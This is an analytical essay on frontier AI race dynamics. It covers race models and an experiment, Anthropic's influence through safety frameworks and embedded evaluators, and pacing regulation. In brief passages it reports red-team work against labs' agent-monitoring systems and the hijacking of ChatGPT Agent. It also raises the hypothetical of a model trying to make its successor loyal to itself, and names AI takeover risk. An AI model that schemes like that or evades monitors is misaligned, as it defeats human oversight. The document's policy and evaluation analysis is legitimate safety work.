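In evolutionary models, players follow simple strategies and tend to copy those that earn more, rather than calculating an equilibrium. The Anh Han of Teesside University and his co-authors have used such models since 2020 to study AI races, including how regulation and incentives affect unsafe development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) contains a recent version.

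Two players choose between Safe and Unsafe in each round. Safe moves a player forward one step, while Unsafe moves it one and a half steps and earns it more in that round. The race lasts at least five rounds, and after that each round has a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end gets a prize of 100 units, or each gets half if they tie. But the winner may have a setback and lose all its earnings. The chance of this is proportional to how often the winner chose Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, if it chose Unsafe every time.

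Fernández Domingos and Han compare four strategies. One always plays Safe, one always plays Unsafe, and two copy the opponent's last move after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. When players closely imitate successful strategies, always playing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, the copying strategy that starts with Unsafe does best, and at 90%, the one that starts with Safe does best.

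When one player always chooses Safe, the result resembles the Armstrong example. The rival can win by choosing Unsafe once, because it ends half a step ahead. In the 60% version, it then expects to earn about 102 units and has about an 8% chance of a setback. If it chose Unsafe in every round, it would expect only about 49 units. One player's restraint therefore lets the other win fairly safely. In the 10% version, the rival does about equally well either way, so it has little reason to be careful.

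One-sided restraint lowers risk in this game if the winner has enough to lose from its own recklessness. But the setback hurts only the winner, so the game doesn't cover a disaster that harms everyone.

### The 2026 race experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han also had people play the game online for small sums of money. They recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each player took the role of a company and could see both sides' earlier choices, progress and accumulated risk. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 58% of the time on average.

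Both preregistered predictions failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and players' appetite for risk in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices. In the 10% version, which the researchers added later, people chose Unsafe somewhat more often (64%, compared with about 56% in the other two).

The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, and the evidence for it is weak. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. The effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After choosing Unsafe, however, players who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again than those who were behind.

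The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. If a player had just been safe and was in an average position, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by more than 80%, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 65%. This result was clearly significant in every version of the main analysis. It suggests that safe behaviour may encourage a rival to be safe too, but Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations may not be causal.

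They also note that the race was short and simple, that players risked only their own earnings, and that every player faced the same kind of competition. No version required one player to be safe while leaving the other free to take risks, so the experiment doesn't directly test one-sided restraint. If falling behind makes people less careful, a developer returning from a pause might be tempted to cut corners to catch up, but a small effect among people playing for a few pounds is weak evidence that an AI company would do so.

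### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a race between two firms that can change speed at any time and react to each other. Each firm chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, the maximum. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research and preparation, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk can grow as that firm gets further above the threshold.

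A firm's profits grow with its own capability, at rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at the lower rate β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of a race as an "effective hazard", which is a constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth the same to the firms. They reach three results for firms whose choices depend only on the current positions:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
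- If it is between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

In the middle range, the effect of a leader's slowdown depends on what the rival does after catching up. In one example with g = 0.5, the leader starts at the threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival, and slows to the threshold's speed. The rival continues at full speed and catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the slowdown only postpones the danger, and the leader loses its lead. The leader's expected profits are then about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start, so it would choose to race.

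Above the upper value, the danger is great enough that a leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if it knows its rival never will. A short safe period is worth more to it than the lead it gives up.

In this model, one-sided restraint can't make the race riskier. The rival is already moving at full speed, so if the leader slows, the most capable AI model at any moment is no more capable than it would have been otherwise. If the leader stops for good, the frontier is delayed by the length of its lead. This result depends on both firms' AI models being equally dangerous at the same level of capability. If the rival's were more dangerous, the leader would have to weigh the delay against the extra danger once the rival passed it.

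Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that can hide its progress can race and build a lead before its rival notices. With g = 0.5 and a four-month delay in detection, it gains the equivalent of two months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten this delay.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes races more dangerous. But the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Firms that can respond over time can also use information to check that a rival is still holding back, and to threaten to race if it isn't.

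### Discounting, shared hazard and the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models why labs race and how much one lab's restraint would achieve. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their compute to use to make their AI more capable. In the model, slower progress leaves more time for safety research, which makes later AI systems less dangerous.

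A lab has three reasons to hurry. It discounts the future, so it prefers to be paid earlier. It counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, because the other two labs bear the rest. And arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan combines these into a hurdle, the smallest reduction in danger for which a racing lab would accept one more month of delay:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

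Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps in the contest, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, the uncounted danger for 0.5, and the contest for 7.5. Under a common rule for all labs, the hurdle would be 0.25% a month.

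The contest between labs looks like the dominant factor partly because Gan set the parameter κ so that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research. The results also rely on an AI Futures Project scenario in which full-speed development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A rule shared by all labs cuts that chance to 6%. Removing the contest achieves 91% of this reduction if it is done first, but 39% if labs already take into account the full danger they create. If the initial chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, these shares fall to 69% and 20%.

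One lab's restraint lowers the risk, but by much less than the same restraint by all three.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Most of the gain from one lab's restraint comes from the danger that lab no longer creates. If its rivals stayed at 50% while it dropped to 0.06%, the risk would still fall to about 61%. The rivals' slowing accounts for the remaining four points of the reduction.

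If N labs start level and one holds back slightly, the others slow down when the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up when it is worth less. With two labs, the other always slows down. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times that value for the others to slow down, and with four, more than eight times. Gan's main case is exactly on this boundary, so small changes to the assumptions could make rivals either slow down or speed up.

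In the model, an extra competitor also makes the other labs go faster. With two labs instead of three, each uses 11% of its compute for capability research instead of 50%, and the risk is 53% instead of 75%. In this comparison, Gan holds the industry's total danger at a given research share fixed, so the whole drop in risk comes from weaker competition. The risk is also lower with fewer labs if each lab's own danger stays fixed. These results support critics who think Anthropic's presence speeds up the race, but they depend on a prize contest that Gan assumed rather than measured.

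All the labs in this model spend 5% of their compute on safety, so it can't show what happens when a careful lab gives way to careless ones.

### Danger from the first developer or from all of them

The models' conclusions differ partly because they assume different sources of danger. In the Armstrong model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so if a careless team wins instead of a careful one, its lack of precautions determines the whole risk. In Gan's model, every lab adds some danger, as in the earlier example of three developers at the frontier.

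Even when every lab adds danger, differences in care affect how much the others would have to speed up to cancel the benefit of one lab's restraint. In an invented example, three equally careful labs each contribute 10 units of danger. If one stops, the other two would have to become 50% more dangerous to cancel the benefit. If the lab that stops is much more careful and contributes only 2 units, the others would have to become only 10% more dangerous.

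Someone who expects the first powerful AI to decide everything therefore has more reason to worry about who wins. If several companies will run dangerous models at the same time, anyone arguing against restraint also needs evidence that rivals would speed up.

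## Whether a lab must stay at the frontier to change how others behave

In the race models, each developer chooses its own precautions in response to danger and competition. Anthropic says it can also change its rivals' choices by setting an example, which is its main answer to critics who think it only adds another competitor. If Anthropic is right, slowing it could do harm beyond the loss of its lead, because rivals might stop copying its precautions. How much harm depends on whether its influence comes from being first, from being close to first, or from work that doesn't require a frontier model.

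### The channels of the race to the top

In his November essay, Amodei describes several ways one company can improve others. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes and compete for recruits, and sometimes customers, who favour careful companies. Its detailed reports on risk can also help the public and lawmakers oversee the whole industry. Anthropic gave another reason to stay close to the frontier when it announced its first scaling policy in 2023, writing that work with frontier models was essential to developing new safety methods.

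| Channel | Position it seems to need | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published techniques | Near the frontier for some methods, none for others | Rivals can use a good method whoever invented it |
| Recruits | Near the frontier | Many researchers want to work on strong models |
| Customer demand | Near the frontier | Customers move quickly to newer models |
| Example to rivals | Near the frontier | A competitor can show that a precaution is affordable |
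| Evidence for lawmakers | Near the frontier, or access to a company that is | The most worrying evidence comes from the strongest models |
| Safety research | Near the frontier, or access to a company that is | Some problems appear only in strong models |

None of these channels strictly requires a lab to be in first place. Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works from behind, though less powerfully, and that being ahead speeds up the field. A company deciding whether to try to lead therefore has to compare the influence it would gain with how much it would speed up the field, and Amodei does not estimate either.

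The evidence on recruits is mostly Amodei's account of what happens when candidates tell other companies why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz likes the practice but worries that candidates may praise a policy because they think it will help them get hired, which would mislead other companies about how much the policy matters. Anthropic would probably have less influence through recruiting if it fell far behind, since some researchers left Google DeepMind partly because they were frustrated with its place in the race. Customers can also push a lab to be less careful, as the Defense Department did when it demanded fewer limits on Claude.

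### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic's best example of changing how other developers behave is the safety framework. Its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 19 September 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that in such a policy, a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones.

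Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI published its version in December 2023. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented Google DeepMind's on 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. "A few months" is therefore fair for OpenAI but understates Google's delay.

The companies copied the general structure of a framework, which says how a company will test models for severe risks and reduce those risks through security, safeguards and internal accountability. They copied one another's best practices far less well. Stelling and colleagues' study found a wide gap between the median framework and the best existing practices.

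Governments may deserve some of the credit for the spread of these frameworks. Google DeepMind published its framework just before a summit in Seoul where, according to METR, sixteen companies promised to write one. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reports that Google's next version, which added the risk of deceptive models, appeared a week before another summit, in Paris. Four more companies later joined the Seoul promise, but by December 2025 only twelve companies had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) among the signatories that had not.

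The idea came from outside the labs, and in 2023 Anthropic credited the Alignment Research Center, then METR's parent organisation. But Anthropic was the first major AI company to adopt a scaling policy, which showed rivals that a company selling frontier models could operate under one. Anthropic was not in the lead at the time, since OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index until February 2024. The clearest success of the race to the top therefore needed a lab near the frontier, but that lab did not have to be in first place.

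Some places have since made frameworks a legal requirement. Anthropic says its policy and others like it helped shape rules in California, New York and the European Union. Researchers outside the company agree. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, says the frameworks served as a foundation for these laws. A developer covered by one of these laws has to publish a framework even if Anthropic falls behind its rivals, so this part of Anthropic's influence would survive a slowdown.

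Some good practices started outside Anthropic. OpenAI says it has supported independent pre-release tests of its models since GPT-4, which came out six months before Anthropic's policy. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that the two companies tested each other's public models in August 2025. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's reasoning models were aligned at least as well as its own, and OpenAI found that Claude was weaker at resisting some attempts to get around its safeguards. Each company learned about its own models from a rival that was roughly level with it.

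### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman matched the promise on the day Amodei's essay appeared. Rivals had taken months to copy Anthropic's framework, but a promise is easier to make than a finished policy, and both OpenAI and Anthropic soon tried to limit what they had agreed to.

Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared trade secrets would leak. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve full reports.

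Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. A week later it announced the terms described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and Mowshowitz went through them term by term in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, with six staff inside; SecureBio and Accenture's Faculty at an earlier stage | Apollo Research, with a team of six; METR; Transluce; Goodfire |
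| Scope | For METR, access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | A set topic for each, such as METR's study of the largest reinforcement learning run |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; limits on which staff evaluators can talk to |
| Publication | No veto over METR's findings, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions; SecureBio needs approval | Terms vary; Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
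| Length | Not announced | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce's first assessment |

Anthropic came fairly close to keeping its promise with METR and less close with its other evaluators. It named Faculty first, but Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the lab.

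OpenAI fell further short. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. None of the four agreements covers checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which Mowshowitz considers the main job of such an evaluator. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar criticisms, though Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

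OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to give deeper access over time. Three safety researchers it had recently fired see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

It is also unclear how much of this OpenAI did because of Anthropic. Altman made his promise after the Hugging Face attack had put OpenAI under pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November the company linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that AI companies signed in September. Anthropic's example probably explains the speed and wording of the promise better than it explains the final terms. OpenAI offered less than Anthropic had a month earlier, even though Anthropic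 led the main public index when OpenAI signed.

### What did not spread, and what weakened

Some of Anthropic's practices, such as having a dedicated executive risk officer, had not caught on by 2025. Risk reports have spread more widely. Shortly after Version 3.0 appeared, Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company explained in a structured way why it had decided to proceed with a model. By November, OpenAI and Google had published risk reports too. But California's law requires regular reports on catastrophic risk, so these companies may have been responding more to the law than to Anthropic's example.

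If rivals copy Anthropic when it tightens its rules, they may also copy it when it loosens them. Williams and Freund worried that other developers would use the end of Anthropic's pause pledge as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adding the new reports Anthropic had introduced to compensate. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped similar promises by July, but some of this came before Anthropic's change. In April 2025 OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had also widened its escape clause in the second version of its policy. Nobody has shown how much of this general weakening Anthropic caused.

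OpenAI paused some training in August and September when its own agents caused trouble, even though Anthropic had dropped its pledge months earlier and no longer set a leading written example.

In version 3.0, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if it has strong evidence that they are more effective, provided the cost is comparable. If other companies promised the same, the most careful lab could get the others to improve their protections even if its models were not the most capable. Such promises would depend on each company disclosing enough about its protections for the others to compare them.

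### Whether the standard is high enough

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing towards a "top" that is "still woefully inadequate". He thinks Anthropic draws other companies into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and that the second doesn't make up for the first if the practices are too weak to control what the companies build. He adds that Anthropic could set the same example from second place or while sharing first.

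The ratings partly support him. Even Anthropic got only 34% for its framework and a D+ for existential safety, so a rival that copied Anthropic perfectly would still have large gaps.

Anthropic does not always meet its own standard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that the company disclosed in its August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters that should stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside workers rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Rivals that copied the filters could have made the same mistake. But Anthropic's disclosure is also worth copying, and a company could publish such lapses whether or not it was at the frontier.

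The lower Anthropic's own safety standard, the more its example has to reduce rivals' risk to offset the risk it adds. Suppose, using invented figures, that two rivals would each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year if Anthropic did not exist, and that Anthropic adds a 1% chance of its own. For the world to be no worse off, Anthropic's example has to cut each rival's chance to about 1.5%, a reduction of a quarter. If Anthropic is as dangerous as they are, its example has to halve their risk. If Anthropic also speeds them up, the required reduction is larger still.

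A defender of Anthropic can reply that weak frameworks gave lawmakers something to build on, and that rules can become stricter as the evidence improves. This is a reasonable argument for having made the frameworks, but a weaker one for staying at the frontier, because lawmakers can now tighten the rules without Anthropic's help.

### Influence without a frontier model

METR trains no frontier models, yet it has shaped the industry's practices from the start. METR reports that it tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release and testified to the US Senate in September about incidents involving AI agents. It says it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found new weaknesses at both companies.

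METR can also contradict a lab in public. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of problems such as the sample size and wording. A rival lab would have had an obvious motive for making the same criticism.

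Government bodies have similar influence. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer for a customer. The testers combined these flaws with a method of hijacking the agent to carry out a full attack, which succeeded about half the time. The UK AI Security Institute helped test safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI says this work strengthened its safeguards. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra also led OpenAI to supply a safer version before release.

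All these bodies depend on access that companies can refuse. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for a joint report early in 2026. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. Even so, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the need for good relations affected METR's judgement. METR contested relatively few redactions and sometimes held back unflattering claims.

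A frontier lab that welcomes scrutiny can help outside evaluators by making it awkward for rivals to refuse the same scrutiny. Anthropic may have had this effect on OpenAI in September. Anthropic would probably keep some of that influence in second or third place, as long as its models were still worth examining. If it lost that influence entirely, outside testing would continue because the other companies already cooperate to some extent, but they might offer less if no competitor was offering more.

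### Whether rivals would copy restraint

A leading lab might change its rivals' behaviour most by stopping. People tend to discount a company's warnings about AI while it keeps building the technology, but the warnings are harder to dismiss if the company gives up revenue or its lead. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have prompted collective action. They don't expect the same reaction to a report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies releasing the model.

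Karnofsky expects rivals to take advantage of the opportunity and outsiders to think the company deluded. He may be right about the rivals, but politicians and the public could also respond, and their response is hard to predict from how competitors behave.

The pauses of 2026 are weak evidence for either side, because Anthropic may have delayed in response to OpenAI's pause or to the same run of incidents.

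First place matters more here than in the other channels. If a company in third place stops, it gives up less and does not slow the frontier, and others may assume it had fallen behind anyway. But a leader gains this influence only by risking its lead. If Anthropic wants to stay first so that its restraint will one day influence others, it needs to be willing to stop at some point, and rivals need to know roughly when. Karnofsky keeps his list of circumstances that might justify a pause private, so other companies can't commit to pausing under the same circumstances.

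Even a modest chance that rivals would follow can increase the value of a pause. In the earlier example, developer A leads B by two months and C by three. A six-month stop by A delays the dangerous capability by two months if nobody follows and by six if B and C both stop too. If there is a one-in-four chance that both follow, and otherwise neither does, the expected delay is three months.

A could also stop for six weeks and watch what the others do. It would still be first if nobody followed, but a pause that gives up so little might not impress rivals and governments. Anthropic's November delay is roughly this kind of test. If OpenAI or Google postponed one of its own training runs without first having a new incident, or adopted a waiting period like Anthropic's, that would be much better evidence that restraint can spread than another promise would be.

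## What changes when rules bind every domestic developer

If a law made OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI slow down along with Anthropic, it would no longer matter whether they would have followed Anthropic's example voluntarily. Experts cited in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) think the employees' pacing petition reflects a wish for such rules. They say the labs want a neutral party to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

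### The premises a common rule removes

A rule that slowed every domestic developer equally would remove two of the five premises, at least within the country. Domestic rivals would no longer keep advancing while the careful developer held back, so it would not lose its position to them. Anthropic might still be more careful than xAI, and it might still matter a great deal which of them led, but neither would be a reason to oppose the rule, because the rule would not change their order. Only developers outside the rule could move ahead. Under a US law, these would be mainly Chinese companies, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a slowdown threatens the American lead less than many people think.

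In practice, no rule would slow everyone equally. Suppose again that developer A leads B by two months, and that a law delays A by a months and B by b months. Then:

A stays first if a − b is less than 2

time bought = the smaller of a and b + 2

| Delay to A | Delay to B | First to the capability | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None (A slows alone) | B | 2 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | B | 5 months |
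| 6 months | 5 months | A | 6 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | A | 6 months |

If B escapes half of a six-month delay, the law still gains five months, compared with two when A slows alone, but the less careful company, B, finishes first. A longer delay has to apply more evenly to keep A ahead. B overtakes A if it escapes more than a third of a six-month delay or more than a sixth of a twelve-month one.

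### Laws that mainly require disclosure

California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier AI, and the EU's AI Act has special duties for general-purpose models. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups the three state laws as transparency legislation. Anthropic supported them because the risks were still unclear, and disclosure would give lawmakers evidence for more precise rules later. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, also from June 2026, that would add regular audits.

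| Law | Who has to comply | Main duties | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, also above $500 million | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | Fine of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
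| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU; the strictest duties normally start at 10²⁵ operations | Test for and reduce large-scale risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal of the model from the EU market |
| Federal draft of June 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models, above $500 million | Publish a safety plan; hire licensed auditors every six months | Fine of up to $1 million per violation per day |

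None of these rules sets a minimum wait between training a model and using it. Under California's law, a developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model. Mowshowitz writes that the major labs already test their models before release, so most of the extra work is probably documentation that staff can do while development continues. The EU has a stronger power, to remove a model from its market, but the developer could still train its next model and sell the current one elsewhere.

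A modest standard like this could work in a careful developer's favour. Anthropic already publishes frameworks and risk reports, so a duty to do so adds little to its work, while a less careful rival may have to hire people and run new tests. The argument that rules hold back the responsible company is therefore a weak objection to disclosure laws. However, these laws also do very little to slow AI development.

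### Amodei's five principles

In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. By November he wanted it to be able to block training and internal use as well. The five principles in his second pacing essay would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI, and some could slow development much more than others.

| Principle | What it would require | Likely effect on speed |
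|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally; public disclosure of serious incidents | Small |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or licensed outsiders; government power to block release, training or internal use | Small until the government blocks a model, then possibly large |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access for outsiders at every frontier company | Small, but they make the other rules easier to enforce |
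| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help improve future frontier models, with an exception for safety work | A few months |
| Pacing | No training or deployment above set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety | Depends on the thresholds, which Amodei does not propose |

Amodei would model such rules on aviation, where a regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft. But AI Futures Project notes that US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Its own illustrative limit for each AI company is far looser, at a 1% risk of an AI takeover per month, and it thinks even that might be extremely hard to meet. An AI regulator would also have far weaker evidence than an aviation regulator has when deciding whether a model met such a standard.

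### How much a waiting period would slow AI research

The speed limit is the most concrete of the five. Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He uses the AI Futures Project model that he applied to Anthropic's own measures, and generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. He stresses that both estimates are very uncertain.

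Gould and Bostock (2026) got a similar result for superintelligence, a later milestone, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They used the same group's model, so the two estimates are not independent. The delay is short because researchers keep using the newest AI model already available to them, which is only slightly weaker. In the earlier invented example, where each model makes research 25% faster than the last, a 60-day wait delays research by only 12 days, so five waits add up to a two-month delay. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei hoped pacing would provide an extra year or two, which this rule would not do.

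A longer wait would help, and AI Futures Project suggests that companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The public would then usually have a new model before the developer could use it to build the next one, so society could respond to it sooner. The rule would have the most effect if AI would otherwise speed up research very quickly. People who doubt that this will happen can also support the rule, because they would expect it to hold developers back very little.

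The wording would determine whether the wait applied equally to every developer. Amodei would apply it to models with "significantly greater capabilities". If regulators compared each new model with the frontier, only the leader would have to wait, and a company in second place could use its new models immediately until it caught up. If they instead compared each model with the same developer's previous one, a company might divide a large advance into steps too small to count. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait covers only models that advance the frontier, so a law that copied it would favour companies behind the leader.

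### Caps on research compute and thresholds tied to safety

AI Futures Project would rather limit the compute that companies use to make their models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log every job it runs, classify the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. A cap would then force the company to move compute from capability research to safety work and serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay when AI research starts rapidly speeding itself up by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to establish a more lasting policy.

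The main attraction of capping the share of compute used for capability research is that outsiders can check a number more easily than a judgement about safety. AI Futures Project also argues that a limit on compute would apply to all frontier companies equally, so a government could not easily use it to punish one of them. But a percentage cap favours whichever company owns the most hardware, whether or not that company is careful. Suppose company A has 100 units of compute and company B has 150, and each uses 60 for capability research. Under a 15% cap, A could use 15 units and B 22.5, giving B 50% more than A when they had previously been level.

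Amodei prefers thresholds tied to safety, and AI Futures Project has also made much of the case for them. A fixed cap adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. A threshold could slow companies more at later stages, when the danger is greater and AI models can do more of the safety research. It could also reward particular precautions. If a company caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, slowing down would help, but withdrawing the model would help more. A company might also choose a safer but less efficient design if this let it pass an assessment sooner. When the assessment is accurate, such a rule slows careful developers less than careless ones, which is the opposite of what opponents of restraint fear.

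In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that anyone can make such assessments accurately, because researchers don't yet know how to show, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects auditors to approve dangerous models because the pressure to continue will be large. He also compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, since a company may stop more slowly than it expected. Someone could also steal a method or model that the company was not yet allowed to deploy.

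His objections are strongest for the next year or two, before better assessment methods exist. For that period he suggests a six-month wait before companies can use a model for AI research, a strict limit on research compute, or both. But someone who thinks the danger is several models away might reasonably accept a slower start in return for a rule that could become stricter later. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that if nobody works out the mechanisms now, policymakers will later turn to flawed ones.

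### How a common rule can favour the less careful

A rule helps a careless company most when that company breaks it and its rivals obey. Lifland (2026) writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors. It could evade a waiting period, for example, by running its newest model on hidden hardware while auditors watched the rest. Auditors would need to see all of a company's compute, which is more access than OpenAI gave its evaluators in November.

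Fines may not deter this. One continuous violation of the June draft would cost up to $365 million a year, about half a percent of what Anthropic earns in a year at its third-quarter rate. A company that expected to gain a lasting lead might pay rather than comply. The power to stop a training run would be a better deterrent, if regulators were willing to use it.

Companies can also meet a rule's formal requirements without doing the safety work behind them. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doesn't see how to design one that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. A careful company might then spend months fixing a problem that its rival dismisses in a paragraph. This could leave the careful company worse off than a simple cap would, because how much work each company did would depend on its honesty.

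A company can avoid rules that apply only above a revenue threshold by keeping its revenue low. A well-funded lab could train the best model in the world, sell nothing, and have no legal duties under those rules. A threshold based on compute, which Amodei proposed in June, would work better. But as training methods became more efficient, developers could train dangerous models with less compute, so the regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold.

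Moving abroad looks harder. If a US law covered both training in American data centres and sales to American customers, a developer would have to give up both to escape it. Most of Anthropic's large contracted suppliers are American, and the government controls exports of advanced chips and can regulate some compute overseas. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule in November to address Chinese developers renting restricted chips through foreign data centres. A small team could still leave more easily than a company like OpenAI, so relocation is a more serious worry under a rule that lasts for years.

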